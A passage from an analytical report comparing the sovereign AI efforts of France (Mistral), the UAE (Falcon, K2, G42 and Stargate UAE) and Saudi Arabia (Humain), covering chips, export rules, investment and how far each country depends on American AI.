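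A monopoly project would put pressure on Mistral at the same point, because under MacAskill's plan France could buy chips of this class only if it joined. The limit on training would also matter more to France than to India. If all 13,800 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel trained one model, at the same 40% efficiency assumed for Sarvam, they would pass the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest in less than a day and MacAskill's in a little over two years. A 1-gigawatt site with the same number of chips per megawatt would pass MacAskill's limit in about five weeks. So if Mistral builds what it plans for 2030, France would need the project's permission for training runs that Mistral could do alone.

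In July 2026, Microsoft agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of computing in Mistral's data centres to serve its own cloud and AI customers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026). Mistral will equip the new capacity with thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) said in a joint statement. Microsoft will also offer Mistral's models to its customers, including on servers with no outside connection.

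The deal gives Microsoft no way to turn off Mistral's models. If the US government ordered Microsoft to withdraw, Mistral would keep the data centres but lose a very large customer, perhaps while still owing money on the chips. This financial dependence could become serious. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that combining American and European technology would give "continuous and assured access". American companies rarely had to make that promise before June.

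Microsoft and Nvidia also own shares in Mistral, although Microsoft did not buy more in the July deal. *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?* (Boero, 2026) examines how far the company still controls its capital, given its American, Asian and Gulf investors. Shareholders can't recall weights that customers have downloaded, but they could press the company to keep its next model closed if closed models earned more. Customers who chose Mistral for its openness would then be left with an ageing model. The government has legal protection against a sale, since France screens foreign purchases of companies in sensitive technologies, including AI.

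French officials would not necessarily count these ties as a failure. The Prime Minister's circular of 5 February 2026, which DINUM quoted at an Assemblée nationale hearing, defines digital sovereignty as a nation's ability to act autonomously in its strategic fields while keeping its technological dependencies under control. By that definition, a country that buys Nvidia chips can still be sovereign if it could cope without the next delivery. France probably could cope if a ministry needed a model to summarise documents, but it could not if a company wanted to train a competitor to the best American models.

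### How far behind the best models

Independent testers rank Mistral's best model first outside the United States and China. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored the preview of Large 4 at 38 on its general index in October 2026. Open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all scored higher.

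Mistral spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, before it released the weights. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports the improved version's results. Outside firms ran the tests below, though Mistral chose which ones to publish.

| Test | Mistral Large 4 | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents (Artificial Analysis) | 48% | About level with GLM-5.3, the best open model |
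| Finding and fixing security flaws (Artificial Analysis) | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 57%, Xiaomi's MiMo 56% |
| Blind comparison of code against GLM-5.3 (Surge) | Preferred 64% of the time | 36% |
| Blind comparison of code against Claude Opus 5.5 (Surge) | Preferred 22% of the time | 78% |

The last row is the only comparison with a closed American model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Blind human graders preferred Opus 5.5's answers to Large 4's more than three times out of four. Opus 5.5 is not Anthropic's strongest model, so Large 4 is further behind the frontier than this result shows. Mistral published the result on its own promotional page for Large 4. LeMagIT also concluded that Large 4 can't rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

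Coding is also Mistral's main focus, so the comparison if anything overstates how good its models are overall. Large 4 is still a strong fallback, and far stronger than anything India's mission has produced. If the French government lost access to American AI tomorrow, it would have to use a worse model, but still a modern one, which makes the threat of a cut-off less frightening.

### American AI in French offices

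The state has barred its officials from using ChatGPT and similar tools and imposed a French model instead, according to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026), an interview with David Amiel, the minister for public accounts. Many officials had been using such tools. In an April 2026 government survey, 89% of the public employees who responded said they used AI at work, and 55% said they used tools outside the official framework (modernisation.gouv.fr, *Perception des agents publics sur l’arrivée de l’IA au travail*, 2026). People who use AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, so the true shares are probably lower. Cunéo and colleagues cite a figure of 40% for unauthorised use among local authority staff.

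The state's evaluation of the assistant, DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), surveyed testers in the finance and justice ministries. Of these, 56% said they used foreign tools such as ChatGPT less often at work because of the assistant. But 57% thought other AI tools met their needs better, and one tester said ChatGPT's answers were fuller and better structured. Most testers still liked the assistant, and 65% would recommend it to a colleague. Senior staff made up 86% of the sample.

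Use during the trial was light. numerique.gouv.fr's *L'Assistant* reports more than half a million messages from 10,000 users in six months, or about two per user each week. A million new accounts will not by themselves replace ChatGPT, and officials who find the French tool weaker or run into new limits on its use can still open ChatGPT on their phones.

Companies are under no such ban. Airbus signed an agreement with Mistral for its aircraft business in May 2026 and has since extended it to cybersecurity, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026). Mistral also lists the shipping group CMA CGM among its customers. But Microsoft would be unlikely to commit billions to computing in Mistral's data centres if it expected European companies to stop buying its AI services. Many firms can use a French model for confidential work and an American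 one where quality matters most.

### A strategic purchase or an ordinary investment

The case that the French state is buying capability rests mainly on the contracts and the ban. With the ban, the government chose for a million people a tool that its own testers think is worse than foreign ones, so it must have valued something else more than quality. The armed forces pay for models that run on infrastructure under French control. The preference for French tools also extends beyond Mistral. In September 2026 two ministers signed a pact with the French software industry to speed up the use of sovereign tools in government, according to numerique.gouv.fr's *Pacte Numérique et IA*. Numspot, a cloud company whose founders include the public Banque des Territoires, is extending Mistral's models from the state-owned Caisse des Dépôts to other public bodies, according to LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine*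 (2026).

Data protection could explain much of this without any interest in capability. Many private employers with no wish to train a model forbid staff to paste confidential documents into a public chatbot. A ministry with the same worry needs a host it can trust, and it might accept an American model on French servers if the American company agreed and French lawyers thought the arrangement safe from American courts. Lecornu cited both dependence and data protection, and the contracts don't separate the two reasons.

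The funding round is weaker evidence, because it looks like ordinary venture investment. South Korea's Samsung led it, American funds joined, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the money was for training "bigger and faster models", according to Kobie (2026), in *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*. These investors expect a profit and don't need France to be independent. Bpifrance supports French companies in many industries, and a shareholder whose stake has nearly doubled in value needs no strategic reason to stay. However, the investors are partly betting that Mistral can sell to governments and companies that want control. If no state cared about being cut off, Mistral's €21 billion valuation would be hard to justify, because several free Chinese models outperform its own.

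France therefore has something close to an attempt at the frontier, with €3 billion behind it, but most of the money comes from private and mostly foreign investors. The state's known purchases would pay for little more than a good fallback, so it has more capability than it paid for as long as the investors stay. A foreign takeover bid would test the state's motives better than another funding round. Bpifrance, as a shareholder, might welcome the price, and the government would then have to decide how much money or lost investment it would accept to block the sale.

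## The United Arab Emirates: Falcon and G42

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) trains its own models and also invites American companies to run theirs in the country. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government-backed research centre, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), both in Abu Dhabi, build its best-known models. G42, an AI company, leads the country's data centre work. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and a brother of the president, controls G42, so its deals are hard to separate from state policy.

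The UAE could buy access to models from OpenAI and its competitors, but it had much less choice about chips. Until July 2026, American companies needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, a barrier that French buyers did not face. The UAE therefore made concessions to Washington in addition to paying for the chips, and those concessions are better evidence of its priorities than an announced budget would be.

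### Falcon and K2

TII released three Falcon models in 2023, with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Falcon LLM Team, 2023) ranked the largest among the three best language models in the world, alongside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large. That was the developers' judgement, and GPT-4 was well ahead, but no Indian model has come as close to the leading models of its time.

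The team trained Falcon, a nearly leading model in 2023, on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon's cloud. Amazon could have stopped the training run or refused to host the next one, but it could not take back the finished weights, which the UAE owned.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. For 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fifth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4 and almost four times the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest.

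TII published the Falcon weights, along with 600 billion tokens of training text. The licence for the two smaller models allows almost any use. The licence for the 180-billion-parameter model was also fairly open, but companies needed TII's permission to sell hosted access to it. Publication makes sense for a country that wants a reputation in AI and hopes to attract researchers, but not for one seeking a secret advantage. TII kept its own copy, so publishing did not reduce its independence.

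TII then turned to much smaller models. The Falcon 3 models, released in December 2024, had up to 10 billion parameters, and the Falcon-H1 models, released in May 2025, had up to 34 billion. Small models take little compute to run and are useful on ordinary hardware, but they are not an attempt to catch up with OpenAI.

MBZUAI launched K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, with G42 in September 2025. It started from the weights of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In December 2025 the university released K2-V2, a model with 70 billion parameters that it trained from scratch, and in January 2026 it used K2-V2 as the base for a new version of K2 Think. MBZUAI's K2 models are unrelated to Kimi K2, a model from China's Moonshot AI.

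The Qwen base was awkward because the UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for American technology (Reuters, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Downloading published weights is a very weak tie, and Alibaba could not withdraw the copy. But MBZUAI would have had to wait for Alibaba's next release to get a better base. Training K2-V2 removed that dependence and probably some embarrassment in Washington.

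The Washington think tank CNAS reports in *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) that, as of August 2026, about 40% of the world's government-backed model projects trained from scratch. It attributes the growth in such projects to fear of being cut off, and finds that all of these models lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. K2-V2 is therefore large for a sovereign model but small compared with models like Kimi K3. K2-V2 would be a reasonable fallback for office work, but it could not replace the best American models.

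### The bargain with Washington

G42 once had investments in China and equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A senior US lawmaker urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. In early 2024 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told Bloomberg that the company had sold all its Chinese investments and no longer needed a physical presence in China, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*. G42 also removed its Huawei equipment.

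Microsoft (2024) announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 moved work onto Microsoft's cloud. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026), the deal rested on a binding agreement with both governments and gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used the technology.

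The two governments made a much larger agreement in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. G42 would build a 5-gigawatt data centre campus, the largest outside the United States, and American companies would help operate it. The agreement reserved the computing capacity for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, and the two governments would tighten checks on customers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

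Draft terms would have let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). Even on these generous terms, G42 would have received only a fifth of the chips, and American companies building in the UAE would have received the rest.

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle will operate it, according to TechGist Africa's *G42’s Stargate UAE*. In return, the UAE agreed to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and Japan's SoftBank. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States across many industries.

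The chips arrived slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or their equivalent. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish those requirements, which suggests outsiders could not judge how strict they were.

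G42 had hoped for 100,000 chips a year. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the U.S. Commerce Department reportedly approved the chip sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) also put the approval in the context of Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories.

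By February 2026, G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check that nobody was using its clusters in breach of US export rules. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, called the system "unprecedented" at a congressional hearing. The first Nvidia chips reached the UAE in May.

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) changed US rules on 10 July 2026 to let Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, import advanced AI chips without a licence. G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) can do the same. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, including state-owned corporations and the government's contractors and grantees. TII and MBZUAI may need one, because the rule doesn't make clear whether a state-funded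 institute counts as an agency or a grantee.

The reasons were partly military. The US government cited the UAE's help during US strikes on Iran, which began in February. Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only country in its new export group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes.

The rule also loosened American control. Earlier licences had limited Chinese customers' remote use of data centres in the UAE, but Just Security notes that those limits do not apply to chips that need no licence. It concludes that the US got little in return. For a few months in 2026, the UAE seemed to have clearly got the better of the deal.

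But the permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again, and the Commerce Department will decide within 30 days. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment. Emirati officials had reportedly already promised that American investors would own most of the company.

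### Who controls the machines

The answers differ a good deal from one building to the next.

| What is in the UAE | Who holds it | Who can use it | What Washington can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's own clusters | G42 | Customers G42 accepts, subject to US export rules | New chips after 6 April 2027, unless it renews the permission |
| Stargate UAE | G42 builds it; OpenAI and Oracle operate it | Customers of the operators | The operators' services |
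| American companies' data centres | The American company | The company's customers | The company's services and its chip supply |
| Chips that government agencies import | The Emirati government | The agencies | Further chips, by changing the rule |
| Falcon and K2 weights | TII, MBZUAI and anyone with a copy | Anyone, within the licence | Chips for training the next version |

The July rule gives Washington no way to shut off machines already in Abu Dhabi. Washington would put pressure on the UAE by holding up the next delivery, or by giving an American operator an order like the one that made Anthropic withdraw its models in June. The department issued the July rule without asking for public comment, and could presumably tighten it the same way.

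Politics could bring that about. Months before the chip approvals, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency venture of the Trump family, and Democrats in Congress have asked about the purchase. Helberg denied that it had obtained the chips, and nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. But the purchase would give a Congress or president who disliked the arrangement a reason to reopen it.

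At the rate assumed for France, 35,000 GB300s could repeat Falcon 180B's training in about 30 hours and would reach MacAskill's limit in eleven months. G42 could therefore own enough hardware to train a very large model.

However, Peng said in January that G42's first chip deliveries would start up the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. By Just Security's figures, 35,000 chips would use only about 100 megawatts, so all of them could go into that cluster, which OpenAI and Oracle run. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. The agencies and institutions would receive the models' outputs from a data center in Abu Dhabi.

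In MacAskill's plan, founding states that host the computing also get kill switches and parts of the key to the weights. The UAE has no known right to either. If OpenAI puts the weights of a leading model on the Abu Dhabi machines, the UAE will be guarding a model it can't use without OpenAI's agreement. The UAE could seize the building, a risk an American government would have to take seriously, but a seizure would end its supply of chips.

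### Construction during the war with Iran

Kamel's (2025) *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* reports that the head of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund expected builders to finish the first 200 megawatts in that quarter. The UAE's embassy in Washington has advertised 500 megawatts for 2026. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the first 200 megawatts as expected during 2026. So the project had slipped by at least a few weeks, and only 4% of the planned campus was near completion.

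A short delay is a good result given the war in the region. After the US and Israel attacked Iran in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. DW reported that the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz held up hardware. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

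The UAE is revising the plan as a result, six people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters. Four said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of one 10-square-mile campus. Two people said the first phase should go ahead with some added protection, and the rest would be dispersed. Officials are considering air defences, underground halls and, for military data, sites inside mountains in the north and east. G42 says work is going as planned.

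Just Security assumes that protecting a data centre in the UAE would add a six-month delay, 10% to non-computer construction costs, and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment each year. On those assumptions, the data centre would probably earn less than one in the United States. If the UAE keeps building anyway, that would be some evidence that it wants the campus for security or diplomacy rather than commercial return.

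The war also changed what independence requires. In March, Iranian drones, rather than an American order, cut off service to an Emirati ministry that relied on Amazon. The computers that failed were already in the UAE, so hosting the service domestically would not have prevented the outage, but spreading it across several smaller sites might have. Essaid (2026) reports in *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* that Aleria, an Emirati company that sells what it calls sovereign AI, first thought of building one centre but now has to distribute its machines for security, according to its chief executive, Eric Leandri.

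### Foreign AI in everyday use

The UAE is still buying foreign AI, and buying more of it. Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 covering government services, energy and investment. Funds in the region were also discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Microsoft puts its investment in the country at $15.2 billion, including more than $5.5 billion to expand its AI and cloud infrastructure there. According to Microsoft, nearly two-thirds of working-age people in the UAE used AI by the end of 2025.

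"We don't need sovereign AI for most of what we do," Leandri told Essaid, but he said it is most critical in the 30% of work that does need it. He counts defence, health records and video surveillance among the sensitive uses. Leandri sells sovereign AI, so he has a reason to exaggerate the need for it, yet he still leaves 70% of the market to foreign services. His company, Aleria, also depends on Washington, because it agreed in March to buy Nvidia infrastructure and isn't on the July list of companies that can import chips without a licence.

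The UAE has also kept ties to suppliers outside the United States. One week after the campus agreement with Trump, G42 (2025) and Mistral announced a partnership to develop AI platforms and infrastructure, from training models to industry applications. Mistral would also "explore" research on frontier models with MBZUAI, a loose commitment. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has put more money into a Paris data centre where Mistral is the main tenant.

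In July 2026, four weeks after Anthropic restored the models it had withdrawn, G42 joined an alliance for open models that Nvidia had started. Open models are the only American AI that Washington can't withdraw after delivery. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) quotes Peng as saying, "Frontier open models are essential."

### The price of the chips

In May 2026 Ambassador Al Otaiba said of the UAE's policy on American technology, "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying, we're doubling down on it." The record mostly supports him. G42 gave up its Chinese investments and equipment, accepted an American company on its board and let American officials watch its clusters. The government promised money for American data centres. In 2009 the UAE had likewise renounced uranium enrichment to get American help with nuclear power.

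Some of these concessions were smaller than they look. Huawei could not have matched Nvidia's chips in quality or number, so G42 gave up a second-best supplier. The investments in American data centres may well make a profit. Accepting oversight was the larger concession, because a national security adviser's company does not normally let another government see who uses its computers.

In return for its concessions, the UAE got a place in the American supply chain, where it would host the machines, serve customers across the region and hold shares in the companies that make the models. A state that mainly wanted AI capability would have asked for more chips of its own and fewer for American tenants, and used a large share of its own chips to train Falcon or K2. The UAE instead went from a 180-billion-parameter model in 2023 to much smaller ones, while its data-centre plans grew enormously.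 Gulf governments may also have hoped that American data centres would bring American protection, but Iran treated the data centres as targets in the war.

There is some evidence against this reading. Training capable models takes chips, and until May 2026 the UAE controlled very few. According to Just Security, Gulf officials hoped for chips that G42 could use to train its own frontier models. The Falcon models may therefore be small more because chips were scarce than because the government wanted small models. If G42 receives hundreds of thousands of chips and still trains nothing large, the supply-chain explanation will look much stronger.

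CNAS argues that no country, however close an ally, will accept full dependence on American AI. The UAE comes closer to accepting it than most, but still funds its own models. It would probably accept output-only sharing for most work if the computers were in Abu Dhabi and it held equity in the provider. Under MacAskill's plan, the UAE would have to buy in as a member because the campus needs a steady supply of Nvidia hardware. It can easily afford to do so.

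The UAE's decision about who owns G42 will show its priorities most clearly. Abu Dhabi is reportedly considering selling G42, its leading AI company, to the Americans to keep its chips, whereas the French government can legally block a foreign purchase of Mistral. TII and MBZUAI are separate from G42, so after a sale the state would still have Falcon and K2 and could run them on machines its own agencies had bought.

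## Saudi Arabia: Humain

Saudi Arabia started later than the UAE and has put most of its AI program into one company. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025, the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh. Humain has an Arabic model called ALLaM, but most of its announced projects are data centres. It also gets AI by hosting a foreign laboratory's computers, buying shares in laboratories, and developing models jointly with a foreign company, all of which India and France have done much less.

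Saudi Arabia could already buy foreign AI when it founded Humain, so building its own model was a choice. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain* (Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI served Saudi users and that the state oil company, Aramco, openly used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Advanced chips were harder to get, as they were for the UAE, and Saudi buyers still need an American licence for them.

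### What Humain does

Humain has four lines of business: data centres, cloud computing, AI models and applications (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). The main application is Humain One, a system for building and supervising AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human help. Humain (2026) announced in May that it would sell Humain One worldwide through Amazon's online marketplace. Humain One will also run on Amazon's cloud, so Humain will depend on an American company to serve these customers.

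Saudi Arabia would build data centres for commercial reasons even if it had no interest in owning a model. Oil has historically brought in 80% of its export revenue, and it wants to sell computing to Africa and Asia instead (Soliman 2025, *Saudi Arabia’s AI ambition, and what it means for the United States*). The government believes that cheap energy and easy permits will let the country run AI for 30% less than it would cost in the United States.

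### Announced, contracted and running

In November 2025, Humain and Nvidia announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. The US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips for Humain that month.

The number delivered does not seem to be public, but it is certainly a small fraction of 600,000. Humain opened its cloud service at the end of August 2026 and says customers already use more than 90% of the first cluster. Customers include the Ministry of Commerce, which uses the service for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. Middle East AI News reports that Humain plans to expand the cloud to about 35 megawatts by mid-2027.

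In October 2026 Humain announced a further 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), about 6,000 chips (14 megawatts) would start to arrive by the end of 2026, and 21,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips (70 megawatts) would follow in 2027. An unnamed American customer would get 50 of those 70 megawatts, and Humain's own cloud would get the other 20, or about 6,000 chips. With the first 14 megawatts, the cloud would get 34 from this plan, which is probably nearly all of its capacity in mid-2027. Those 34 megawatts would be about 12,000 chips, or 2% of the 600,000.

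| Project | Announced | Agreed | Built or running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | Up to 600,000 by late 2028 | About 27,000, most of them subject to final agreements | One cluster of undisclosed size |
| Site for xAI | At least 500 megawatts | Framework agreement | No known construction |
| Oxagon campus on the Red Sea | 1.5 gigawatts | One customer, for up to 50 megawatts | First 100 megawatts under construction |
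| Data centres with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 gigawatt by 2030 | 100 megawatts for Luma AI | No known construction |

Humain is behind its early schedule. In 2025 it expected to open 100 megawatts of data center capacity in Riyadh and another 100 in Dammam in early 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. It may have finished some of the buildings, but its cloud will not fill even one of them by mid-2027.

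MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) confirms that construction has begun at Oxagon, on the Red Sea. The campus has its first customer, the cloud company Nebius, which would move in from late 2027. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) lists a contract worth about $2.3 billion with a Saudi IT company for 250 megawatts of data centres. Humain's targets have grown faster than its construction. Its goal for 2030 was 1.9 gigawatts in September, according to Hancock's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026), and 3 gigawatts by November.

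### Hosting xAI and deploying Grok

In November 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, agreed to develop a data centre of at least 500 megawatts with Humain. It would be xAI's first large site outside the United States. The framework agreement also covers deploying xAI's Grok models across the kingdom, and Humain plans to build Grok into Humain One, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*.

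The 500-megawatt data center that xAI and Humain announced still seems to be only a plan. Oladimeji (2025) noted in *xAI and Humain to Build 500MW Saudi Arabia Data Center* that the companies had not named a location when they announced it. Nexithon Technologies' account of Humain's building projects a year later includes no site for xAI. The unnamed American customer could be xAI, but its 50 megawatts would be only a tenth of what Musk announced.

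A host country has some bargaining power that an ordinary customer lacks. If xAI came to rely on Saudi machines, it would have a reason to keep the Saudi government happy. But xAI would still hold Grok's weights and decide when to change or withdraw the model, and the US government could order it to withdraw the model, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. Saudi Arabia could respond by closing the data centre, but it would then lose the rent and probably its next delivery of chips.

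Saudi Arabia has therefore agreed to output-only sharing for the one model it has announced for the whole country, which neither India nor France has done. But it did so in a competitive market, where it could replace Grok if xAI withdrew it.

### Shares in SpaceX

Humain announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI's last funding round before Musk's SpaceX bought the company. SpaceX converted Humain's holding into its own shares. The stake is about 0.24% of the combined company, according to Circuit's *Saudi Arabia’s Humain took $3 billion stake in xAI*, which credits Bloomberg.

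That stake brings almost no decision rights. According to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), Musk would hold about 83.6% of the votes after the company's June share sale, and he can choose the whole board as long as he has more than half. Musk owns nearly all the Class B shares, and the prospectus figures imply that each carries ten votes. If Humain holds ordinary Class A shares, it has about 0.05% of the votes. Humain called itself a "significant minority shareholder" in xAI but announced no board seat or veto. It probably could not have stopped the merger, which within weeks turned its stake in an AI laboratory into one in a rocket and satellite company.

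The shares do give the kingdom a claim on profits. At the $135 a share that SpaceX expected in June, 0.24% of the company would be worth roughly $4 billion. MacAskill's plan similarly offers outsiders equity without votes. By the method used earlier for India and the UAE, Saudi Arabia would get about 0.05% of the monopoly project for staying in good standing. It has already paid billions for income without influence, so that part of the plan would probably appeal to it. But the shares would not help in a cut-off, when Humain would lose access to Grok and its investment might lose value too.

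Humain also uses investments to find customers for Saudi data centres. "We don't do passive investments," its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said. Humain led a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, an American company that makes video models, and Luma became the first customer for a planned group of Saudi data centres, according to EnterpriseAM. Humain also plans a venture fund of at least $10 billion that will back only companies that use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom.

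### Building models with Mistral

On 24 August 2026, Mistral and Humain announced that they would develop models together, starting with cybersecurity and voice (Mistral, 2026). They also plan frontier models that work well in Arabic. They valued the collaboration at hundreds of millions of euros, several times what French public administrations committed to AI between 2023 and 2025. They didn't specify in the announcement who will pay whom, and some of the money may be rent for Humain's data centres, which Mistral will "explore" using.

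Humain could gain more control from joint development than from Grok or the SpaceX shares. Humain and Mistral define sovereign AI as open-weight AI that customers can adapt, own and run where they choose. If Humain gets the weights of the joint models, it could keep using them after a dispute with Mistral. If its engineers also take part in the training, they would learn some of the methods they need to build the next model alone. Neither is certain, because the commercial agreements were still to come. Humain could instead end up with little more than an Arabic edition of a French model and a share of the sales.

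Mistral's nationality may also have mattered, because an American order to withdraw a model would not bind a French company as it bound Anthropic, although Washington could still cut off its supply of chips. In July, Humain made a similar agreement with Canada's Cohere, covering dedicated computing and sovereign models, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain, Canada’s Cohere join forces on AI infrastructure* (2026). Both deals came within three months of the June cut-off, but Humain was also looking for tenants for its data centres, and both companies need computing.

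### ALLaM and its competitors

The Saudi data and AI authority, SDAIA, began developing ALLaM before Humain existed. Some of the versions it released in 2024 started from the weights of Meta's Llama 2. Kahn writes that ALLaM's developers wanted it to handle Arabic better than its competitors and to avoid culturally and politically sensitive topics.

PIF and Aramco call ALLaM one of the world's most powerful "multimodal Arabic large language models". The claim is modest because the category excludes general models like ChatGPT and Gemini, which also read and write Arabic.

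| Model | Main attraction for a Saudi user | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | Arabic, and local rules on sensitive subjects | Humain |
| Grok | General ability; planned for use across the kingdom | xAI or the US government |
| ChatGPT | General ability | OpenAI or the US government |
| DeepSeek's and Mistral's open-weight models | A copy that the user can adapt | Nobody, once the user has the copy |

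Humain's own purchases suggest that ALLaM is not enough, even in Arabic. A company with an Arabic model as good as the best foreign ones would have little reason to develop another with Mistral. *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* (Alhamawi, 2026) reports that Humain also plans to offer an open-weight model with 3 trillion parameters in the kingdom in December. Another developer probably made this model, since Humain is not known to have trained anything close to that size, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K3 is only slightly smaller. If the model is Chinese, hosting it might cause trouble with Washington, but Humain could run it without its developer's permission.

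The strongest reason for Saudi Arabia to keep ALLaM may be the model's rules on sensitive topics. A government that censors its press may want to decide what a chatbot tells its citizens about religion or the royal family, and holding the weights is the surest way to do that. Under MacAskill's plan, a state in good standing would have no say over the values the AI learns. A foreign supplier could offer local filters, and the kingdom may be content with these, since it has agreed to deploy Grok, which SpaceX advertises as "truth-seeking".

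A shortage of chips will soon be a poor explanation for the lack of a large Saudi model. At the efficiency assumed for France, the first 6,000 chips of the October plan would need about a week to repeat the training of Falcon 180B and about six weeks to do as much computing as GPT-4's training run. But Humain has so far rented nearly all of its first cluster to customers.

### Looking for outside investors

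PIF paid for most of Humain's early growth. By June 2025 it had allocated more than $40 billion to AI ventures, according to Soliman, though it may not have spent that much. In September 2026 Hancock reported that Humain was preparing to go public, and that Amin aimed to list it in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Humain also wanted to raise a $2.5 billion fund from local and foreign investors for data centres. An adviser quoted in Hancock's article said that PIF had told its companies to draw less on the state. Soliman told Hancock that outside investors would also help Humain prepare for a deal with Washington like G42's, which would make chips easier to import.

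Humain's next large funding still came from the state. The government directly owns more than 80% of Aramco, which completed its purchase of 49% of Humain on 1 November. Aramco's contribution was about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, as well as computing and other assets. PIF, the state's wealth fund, kept 51%, but the deal moved much of the cost from PIF to Aramco.

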